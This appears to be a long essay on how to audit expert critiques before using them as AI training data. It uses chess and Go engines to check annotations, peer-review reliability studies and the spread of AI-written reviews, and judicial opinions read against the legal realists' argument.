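*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes an early comparison of two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 diseases. One set came from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A computer program derived the other from a few hundred of the pathologists' diagnoses. The program's rules did better on a few hundred test cases.

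Some of the difference may come from how the researchers turned the descriptions into rules. For example, they assumed that the main symptoms should count for 80% of the evidence and the supporting symptoms for 20%. A modern language model could read the pathologists' descriptions directly, which might narrow the gap.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on 42 tasks, including predicting which short stories win awards, which papers conferences accept and which code changes developers merge. The researchers used AI models to search for criteria that predicted these decisions, then compared the predictions from those criteria with those of a model trained on the texts and decisions themselves. They also tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day a post went up, and estimated how much the criteria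 they hadn't found might improve the predictions.

Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of the shared preference in code, math, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in creative writing and peer review. They say several explanations other than tacit knowledge don't account for the remainder, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. The dataset contains only text, so it doesn't cover visual design.

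The criteria came from AI models that had seen the decisions, so these figures don't show how much the editors and reviewers could have written themselves. The gap was smallest when experts had picked a few winners from a large pool and largest when the public had voted. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

The most important result for training may be that the more a preference model relied on written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it lost. Relying on the unwritten preference did not cause a similar loss of the written criteria. Developers who collect critiques from fiction editors should therefore also train on the editors' choices.

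## Checking expert commentary with chess and Go engines

Chess and Go players' reasons can be checked against a standard outside their profession, which fiction editing lacks. Strong players have written comments for centuries explaining why moves were good or bad, and programs called engines now play far better than any of them. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that no human Go player has reached 3,900 on the Elo rating scale, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

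Expert judgments about chess and Go are also easier to check than many others because both players see the whole board and the games involve no chance. An engine can return to any position and try the move an annotator recommended, whereas a hospital can't repeat a patient's discharge with different notes to compare the results.

### From a comment to a score

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a system for checking chess commentary written by AI models. An auditor could check human annotators' commentary in much the same way.

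1. Extract the annotator's verdict on each move and split the rest of the comment into single claims. Each claim should include the moves that lead up to it, so that it makes sense alone.
2. Have the engine score the position twice, once assuming its own best move and once assuming the move played.
3. Convert both scores into chances of winning and subtract.
4. Compare the loss with a threshold for a real mistake.
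5. Play through any variations the annotator cites and check the other claims on the board.

The third step is necessary because engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the same loss can matter a lot or hardly at all. Hebbar and colleagues use a formula from the chess website Lichess, which simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

where $c$ is the score from the point of view of the player who is moving. A player who drops from nine pawns ahead to six still has a 90.1% chance of winning, down from 96.5%.

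Lichess calls a move good if it lowers the player's winning chances by up to 10 percentage points, an inaccuracy from 10 to 20, a mistake from 20 to 30 and a blunder above 30. Hebbar and colleagues excluded inaccuracies when they scored verdicts, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves for sound practical reasons. An auditor could likewise count criticism as false only if the move lost 10 points or less, and praise as false only if it lost more than 20.

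In an invented example, White lost a game, and the annotator wrote, "Taking the pawn was the losing mistake. White had to play the rook to e1. Now Black's queen comes in down the open c-file." Twelve moves later, White moved the king into the corner, and the annotator didn't comment. Scores are from White's side.

| | Taking the pawn | King to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the best move | +60 | −40 |
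| Score with the move played | −30 | −500 |
| Chance of winning with the best move | 55.5% | 46.3% |
| Chance of winning with the move played | 47.2% | 13.7% |
| Loss in percentage points | 8.3 | 32.6 |
| Lichess label | Good | Blunder |

The annotator blamed the wrong move for the loss. The rook move was slightly better, so the advice to play it was correct, but taking the pawn didn't lose the game. If there is a pawn in the middle of the c-file, the annotator's explanation is also false.

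The engine can do the scoring, but a person or an AI model still has to interpret the sentences. The system by Hebbar and colleagues uses an AI model, which makes mistakes. Four experienced amateur players reviewed 50 of its decisions. Individual players agreed with 83% to 94% of the model's rejections of claims but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, although the sample had only about 15 accepted claims. An auditor should therefore have a strong player read some of the comments that pass.

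### Grading the champions

In an early large project in 2006, Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to grade players rather than comments. They analyzed world championship matches and ranked the champions by how far their moves fell short of the program's choices on average, adjusting for players whose calm style gave them fewer chances to blunder. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first.

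Crafty was weaker than many of the players it was used to rank. In ChessBase's *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko replied that they had evaluated more than 37,000 positions, so small occasional errors would cancel out. But *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that the ranking changed depending on how many moves ahead Crafty searched. It also argues that the method favors quiet players over those who deliberately steer the game into difficult positions where the opponent may go wrong. Averaging over many positions would not remove that bias.

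Auditing comments requires a better engine than ranking players does, because each verdict has to be right on its own. Engine strength is no longer much of a problem. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes a later study by Jean-Marc Alliot, who analyzed 26,000 games with the much stronger engine Stockfish. The objection about style still applies, because a risky move that is a mistake against perfect play may be the best chance against a tired human. An annotator who praises such a move as a practical try may therefore be right.

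### Explaining the game from its result

No one seems to have published a count of how often famous annotations fail an engine check. Hebbar and colleagues took comments on six games from a teaching book in which Irving Chernev explains every move. They discarded the comments that contradicted the engine but didn't report how many there were.

A count would also show how much the result sways annotators. Chess players complain of "annotation by result", in which annotators treat all the winner's moves as part of a deep plan and the loser's as errors. Doctors show the same outcome bias when they review cases that ended badly.

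Chess makes it unusually easy to measure how much a game's result biases its annotators. An auditor can take moves that lowered the player's winning chances by 5 to 10 percentage points, according to the engine, and compare how often annotators criticized the winners' moves and the losers'. If they criticized 30% of the losers' moves and 10% of the winners', the result probably influenced them, because the moves were about equally good. Researchers had to invent matched cases for doctors, but the auditor can use real games because the engine scores each position without using the result.

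### Received opinion in Go

In Go, one expert's verdict can have a lot of influence. Beheim describes an opening move that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor compared to the alternatives, and it soon disappeared from professional play. A model trained on later games and comments would have learned from experts who agreed about the move, but much of that agreement could have come from Go Seigen's verdict.

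Engines later overturned many such judgments. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke with tradition. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play one of them, move 37 of the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a newer version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that he said computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

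He was exaggerating, at least about openings. Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that the main families of openings stayed much the same after AlphaGo. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level. The comparison relies mainly on the first two moves of each game, so it could miss many changes in how players continue. But AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, arrived at openings similar to those humans had chosen. So commentators were probably right about openings in broad outline, though wrong about many of the details.

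#### What players learned from engines

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the engine KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after strong programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved more than their other moves.

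Players learned more from the engines than which moves to memorize. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the same explanation. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

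Professionals reviewed each other's games throughout those 66 years, yet their play barely improved. Their comments may have passed on existing knowledge without correcting mistakes everyone shared. Developers who use old Go commentary should therefore record its date and use an engine to check opening advice from before 2017.

### Verdicts, reasons and rules of thumb

Different errors in a comment need different corrections. A false verdict, such as calling a harmless capture the losing mistake, is the easiest to find because the engine's score contradicts it. Developers can correct the verdict or drop the comment.

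A comment with the right verdict can still give the wrong reason. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) gives an example of a model that correctly called a move good but explained it incorrectly. Reward models can make the same kind of mistake. Some wrong reasons are easy to catch, such as calling a move a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) when it isn't one. The grading instructions in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) treat this as a conceptual error.

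A reason that is true but beside the point is harder to catch. In an example from Hebbar and colleagues, Black checks the white king with the queen. White has only one good reply, after which Black can sacrifice a rook and win White's queen. One AI-written comment praised the check for putting the black queen on a strong square and creating threats against the king. Each statement was defensible and the verdict was correct, but the comment omitted the rook sacrifice, which decides the game.

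An auditor could test such reasons by editing the board. If an annotator says that a move is good because it attacks a bishop, the auditor can put the bishop on a square where the move doesn't attack it and run the engine again. If the move is still best by the same margin, the attack probably wasn't the main reason. The edit may change other features of the position, so the auditor should try several different edits.

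Some reasons are false in a particular position but still useful to a learner. Teachers tell beginners not to push the pawns in front of their king. In a position from research on DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, White does well by pushing one of those pawns two squares, because this gains space and opens lines for an attack. A teacher who criticized the push would be wrong about this position, but a beginner who followed the advice in every game would probably lose less often.

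An auditor can also use the engine to test the rule itself. The auditor can collect a thousand positions from beginners' games in which such a push was possible and compare the results of players who pushed and players who didn't, adjusting for how good each position was. If the rule holds up, developers can keep it as general advice with the exceptions attached, but they should not store it as an explanation of this particular position.

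The vocabulary of chess commentary also seems to describe real features of the game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could predict many human chess concepts from activity inside AlphaZero's network, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero plays

Engines may also use ideas that no annotator has described. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero. They searched for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from lines it rated worse. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI model learn and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

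Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same patterns. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

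Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 positions per round, so these percentages represent about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of positions may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect surprising moves without understanding the idea behind them. But they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

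The grandmasters received no written explanation. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. In one example, most players would continue their attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The word "regroup" describes the move but doesn't explain when a player should make it.

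Still, experts can often put part of an engine's idea into words once they have seen it. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would give White a target for an attack. Developers could collect critiques this way by having experts explain an engine's moves. Because AlphaZero doesn't output reasons for its moves, the explanation would be the expert's interpretation and would need the same checks as any other comment.

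### Commentary written with an engine

AI models can also write the explanations. Hebbar and colleagues had models comment on 325 chess moves, with and without access to an engine and tools for checking the board. They measured how many of the checkable claims were false and, for the 125 moves with expert comments, how many of the expert's points each model covered.

| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert points covered, without tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
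|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Tools made every model more accurate, but two of the four covered hardly any more of the expert's points. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.4, which criticized all 41 bad moves in the test with tools, up from about one in eight without them, but was no better at finding the ideas that experts thought important. The engine showed which moves were bad, but not which facts mattered to a learner. The coverage figures are probably too low, because the automatic grader was stricter than human players and gave no credit for good ideas that the expert hadn't mentioned. Newer models may also do better.

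Grading comments with another AI model does not replace checking their claims against the board. Hebbar and colleagues tested an AI grader from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) on 264 comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. The grader gave about 40% of these comments a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5. It could refer to the engine's scores and a human comment, but it did not verify each claim.

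### Outside board games

AI models can now find mistakes in physicists' work too, although physics has no equivalent of a chess engine. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

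Older test questions have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter physics. After corrections, the model GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%. In another set of physics questions, the paper attributes 86 of 98 rejected answers to faulty questions or reference solutions and only 8 to the model.

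Developers can therefore use a strong model to decide which expert judgments to recheck. In chess, they can usually accept the engine's score, but in physics a disagreement between the model and the expert shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and a person has to find the mistake. If both make the same mistake, they will agree and nobody will recheck the judgment. Chandra and colleagues also compared only final answers, so their test would miss a faulty derivation that led to the correct number.

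Many expert judgments can't be checked against a correct answer. For example, no calculation can show that a physicist was wrong to find a problem uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting, and that current AI agents lack it.

Most critiques mix checkable and uncheckable claims. In the doctor's critique of Note A, anyone can confirm that the note has no plan to restart the furosemide and that the chart shows heart failure. Testing her prediction that the patient will be back within a fortnight requires records from many similar patients. Her view that the missing warning signs are a minor fault depends partly on what a family doctor can be expected to know. Developers can check the first two claims automatically, test the prediction against hospital data, and ask the second doctor to review only the last claim.

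## Using peer reviews as a source of critiques

Scientists were criticizing each other's work in writing long before AI developers began paying for critiques. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks two or more researchers in the field to review it. Each reviewer writes about the paper's strengths and weaknesses and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Many peer reviews are now public, and they are probably the largest open archive of expert critiques. However, Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing. They usually know the field, but many have far less experience than the senior doctor with the discharge notes.

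### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The studies measured reviewer agreement in different ways, mainly with the intraclass correlation for scores and kappa for verdicts.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers on which reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated the parts of this variation for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that they chaired in 2014. The papers themselves accounted for a variance of 1.28, some reviewers' general harshness or generosity for 0.24, and reviewers' personal opinions of particular papers for 1.27. The intraclass correlation is therefore

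$$\text{ICC} = \frac{1.28}{1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27} \approx 0.46$$

Bornmann and colleagues found that agreement between journal reviewers averaged 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in scores came from disagreement. Larger studies tended to find less agreement.

Kappa measures how far reviewers get from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20 papers out of 100. They both accept 8 and both reject 68, so they agree on 76. If they had picked their 20 papers at random, they would have agreed on about 68. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The average kappa for journals was 0.17.

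#### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the papers submitted to NeurIPS to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of this experiment from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same paper. The chance figures in the table assume committees that accept as many papers as the real ones but pick them at random.

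| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 result slightly overstates agreement because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

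The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

### When both reviewers are right

Two reviewers can reach opposite verdicts because they found different real faults, or because one cares more about a fault they both noticed. Their comments could then still be good training data, even though their verdicts would be unreliable.

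The 2021 experiment gives some support for this. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had reached different decisions, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them.

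Reviewers who disagree may be judging different things, but sometimes one of them is wrong. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a paper that some reviewers called novel for its method while others looked at the novelty of its application, so both views could be right. On a protein design paper, reviewers who knew the field's history recognized an older technique that others praised as new.

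#### Comparing the points they raise

The best evidence on individual comments comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms and had 45 scientists in matching fields rate 2,960 of them. Some of the criticisms came from AI models.

Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper, but most of the criticisms were correct. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. They rated 92.3% of the best reviewers' criticisms correct, and 79.1% of the worst reviewers'.

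A correct criticism can still be insignificant or poorly supported, though. Only 48.2% of the best reviewers' criticisms and 36.2% of the worst reviewers' were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The reviews were of papers that prominent journals later published, so reviews from a large conference may be worse.

The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them rated each of 908 criticisms. Both accepted 743, both rejected about 36, and they split on the other 129. They agreed on 86%, but kappa is only 0.28 because two people who each accept 89% of the criticisms would agree 80% of the time by chance. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that, for this reason, kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is, and recommends other measures. When one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other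 agreed only about 36% of the time. This is the more useful figure for training data, and it means developers should get a second opinion before they delete a criticism.

### The errors that reviewers miss

Researchers can measure what reviewers overlook by planting errors in a paper. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study of reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

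If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding an error, and the chances are independent, at least one of three reviewers will find it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to notice is usually hard for the others too. As with the translators' error marks, developers shouldn't assume that anything the reviewers didn't mention was fine.

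AI reviewers miss errors too, but combining several helps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The missing furosemide plan in Note A is also an omission, so critiques that point out omissions may be especially valuable to collect.

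### Review collections and the models trained on them

PeerRead, released in 2018, was an early public collection, with about 10,700 reviews from machine learning and language technology conferences. NLPeer followed in 2023 with about 11,000 reviews from five venues, and it links papers to their revised versions. Both are small compared with the 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. ICLR and NeurIPS run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website where researchers can download public reviews in bulk.

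Developers used about 79,000 reviews from these two conferences to train OpenReviewer-8B, a 2025 model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, including faulty equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations, and tested OpenReviewer-8B on them. They also tested general models, their own system and a detector based on the model Qwen3-14B.

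| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |

Three AI models graded whether each review identified an error, and a person checked their grades for one paper. The gap is far too large to come from grading mistakes, but it doesn't show that training on reviews is harmful, because OpenReviewer-8B is much smaller and older than GPT-5.5, and Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test Llama 3.1 without the extra training. The test also covered only errors with a definite location, so it can't show whether the model learned to judge how important or original a paper is.

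Researchers more often test such models by comparing their scores or verdicts with those of human reviewers, as Kim and colleagues point out. The 2021 NeurIPS results show how misleading this can be. The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with a committee about as often, because the committees rejected about 77% of papers.

#### What human reviews can still teach

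General-purpose AI models already write good reviews. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat unusually good reviews by well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct.

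Human reviews still contain points that the models don't raise. Three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five points, which may have kept some out. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they ignored what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Thousands of reviews from one field could teach a model such norms, including those that ought to change.

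### Problems with the archive

#### Which papers have public reviews

Most journals don't publish their reviews. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers, but its 2021 rules kept reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors released them. Training data drawn from such an archive contains few critiques of really bad work. ICLR also publishes reviews of rejected papers, which helps, but only for machine learning.

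#### Reviews that support a score

A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may look for faults to justify the score, and counting the faults isn't enough to tell whether this happened. *PRAIB* (2026) counted the separate points in 804 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and found an average of 5.93 weaknesses for rejected papers and 5.24 for accepted ones. The difference is so small that the verdict must depend largely on how serious the faults are, or on something the reviewers didn't write down. In two cases in the 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

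Developers can look for biased reviews by comparing how a paper's reviewers describe the same fault when some scored the paper high and others scored it low. If the low scorers call the fault fatal and the high scorers call it minor, the description of the fault may be usable, but its severity is in doubt.

#### Papers and scores that change later

Authors revise their papers in response to reviews, and the public version is often the revised one. Suppose a reviewer complains that a graph has no error bars, and the authors add them. If developers pair that review with the final paper, they will train the model to say that something is missing when it is there. AI reviewers already make this mistake. Kim and colleagues collected 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, and 37 were about this one. They avoided the problem in their own study by using only papers whose pre-review manuscript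 was public.

Reviewers can also change their scores without updating their written reviews, so the reasons they gave explain the old score instead of the final one. One respondent to a survey by the visualization conference IEEE VIS complained that reviewers had done this after a private discussion.

#### Reviews written by AI

AI writes a growing share of the reviews in the archive. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 21%, or about 16,000, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it.

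NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, the software would have wrongly flagged fewer than 80 of the ICLR reviews. The rate could be higher for reviews than for longer texts, but it would have to be far higher to explain the 21%. A harder problem is that some reviewers may have used AI only to write up their own judgments, and a detector can't tell their reviews from ones in which the AI model did the judging.

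Banning AI doesn't solve the problem. ICML, a third large machine learning conference, banned all AI use for some of its 2026 reviewers and allowed the others limited help from AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used AI anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers took part, and the real figure could be higher because some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rule.

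The two rules led to nearly identical scores and decisions, so AI help may do little harm to the conference. It does more harm to a dataset of expert judgments, because a model trained on these reviews would partly be copying other models. AI reviews are also less varied. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two humans.

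Some AI reviews are easy to remove because they are labeled. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI conference added a labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it reviewed in full for 2026.

### Filtering the reviews

Developers can deal with many of these problems in six steps.

1. **Match versions.** Keep a review only if the manuscript that the reviewer read is available.
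2. **Remove AI reviews.** Drop those with labels and run a detector on the rest. Reviews from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are the safest, but they won't reflect newer methods and standards.
3. **Split each review into single points.** Keep the original text as well. General praise can go, because it fits almost any paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) describes one vague AI-written compliment that matched six different strengths named by human reviewers.
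4. **Set the scores aside.** The reviewers' points are more reliable than their verdicts.
5. **Check each point against the manuscript.** An expert or an AI model decides whether it is correct, significant and well supported.
6. **Get a second opinion on rejected points.** Points that only one reviewer raised should stay in if they pass the check, since most valid points will be of this kind.

The fifth step takes by far the most time. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on about 3,870 ratings, or roughly 7 minutes per rating, including time spent reading the papers. The human reviews made an average of 8.8 points, so at that rate an expert would need a little over an hour to check one review. In a trial at the *BMJ* covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers without extra training took an average of 108.5 minutes to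 write a new one, which is less than twice as long. With a new review, developers would also know who wrote it, which version the reviewer read and whether AI was involved.

Checking a whole conference this way isn't realistic. About 60,000 of the ICLR 2026 reviews would remain after removing those that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. *PRAIB* reports an average of 5.58 weaknesses per review. At that rate, the remaining reviews would contain roughly 330,000 weaknesses, and checking each one once would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people.

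AI models could do most of the checking, but the evidence that they are good enough is weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. However, the scientists accepted about 89% of those criticisms, so a program that accepted every one would have agreed with them just as often.

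Revised papers provide a better test of an AI checker. The complaint about missing error bars is true of the first manuscript but not the revised one, so a checker that accepts it for both can't be trusted as a filter. Developers can collect many such pairs without paying experts to label them, though someone should check a sample to confirm that the authors fixed the fault. If the AI checker passes, experts need to review only the points it rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. If it rejects 11% of 10,000 points, as the scientists did, and experts also check 500 of the accepted ones, they will spend about 190 hours instead of the more than 1,200 needed to check all 10,000.

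## Using judicial opinions as a source of reasons

Unlike peer reviewers, who recommend decisions, judges make them and usually have to explain them in public. The explanation, called an opinion, sets out the facts, the relevant law and the steps that lead to the ruling. According to *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), Swiss court clerks estimate that the legal reasoning takes about 85% of the time spent drafting a decision and the facts about 10%. In criminal cases, the split is closer to even.

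Judicial opinions may be the richest public source of long, expert reasons for real decisions, because courts have published so many of them. But judges write opinions to justify their rulings to the losing side, higher courts and the public, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that decided the case.

### The legal realists' argument

In the 1920s and 1930s, American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that the reasons in a judge's opinion often differ from the reasons the judge reached the decision. One of them, Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he decided simple cases more or less by rule of thumb. In difficult ones, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch". He once told the lawyers in a patent case that he would do this. His hunch was that the device was a real invention, and he then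 wrote an opinion with so much legal argument that both sides accepted the result.

The law professor Karl Llewellyn showed why a judge can usually find such arguments. In a 1950 article, he listed pairs of opposing rules for interpreting statutes. For example, one rule bars a court from going beyond the text, while its opposite allows a court to do so to carry out the law's purpose. Both rules have respectable support, so a judge who cites one hasn't explained why the other didn't apply.

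Jerome Frank, who later became a federal appeals judge, was more skeptical about the facts. Witnesses contradict each other, and nobody can reliably predict whom a judge or jury will believe. A judge who favors the plaintiff may find the plaintiff's witnesses more credible, and the opinion will then present their account as fact.

Together, these points make an argument in four steps.

1. In a hard case, the law and the evidence could support a ruling for either side.
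2. The judge arrives at a result by intuition.
3. The judge then looks for rules and findings of fact that support it.
4. Because the judge could have written a respectable opinion for the other side too, the opinion doesn't show what led to the result.

The argument applies only to hard cases. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, note that judges tend to call only a small minority of their cases hard. But in theory, easy cases are more likely to settle out of court without an opinion, so hard cases may be overrepresented in the archive.

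Even when a judge decides by intuition, the written reasons may be reliable. Hutcheson thought good hunches came from experience and close study of the case, and Ralli (2025) also treats intuition as a skill in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*. If years of applying a rule have shaped a judge's hunches, an opinion that cites the rule may be a fair account of the decision, even if the judge thought of the rule afterwards.

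### Reasons that bind and reasons that explain

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A driver who stops at a red light without thinking is still following a rule. For Hart, it matters whether judges were already disposed to follow the rule they cite and whether other lawyers would accept that it applies. He conceded that it is sometimes unclear whether a rule applies. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates, so a judge has to choose. His reply therefore works best for ordinary cases and leaves much of the realists' argument about the hardest ones unanswered.

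Having to write an opinion can also rule out some results. Judges say that a decision sometimes "won't write", meaning that they can't find an acceptable argument for it and have to change their minds. If so, the reasons affect the decision, though they may only limit a choice that has other causes.

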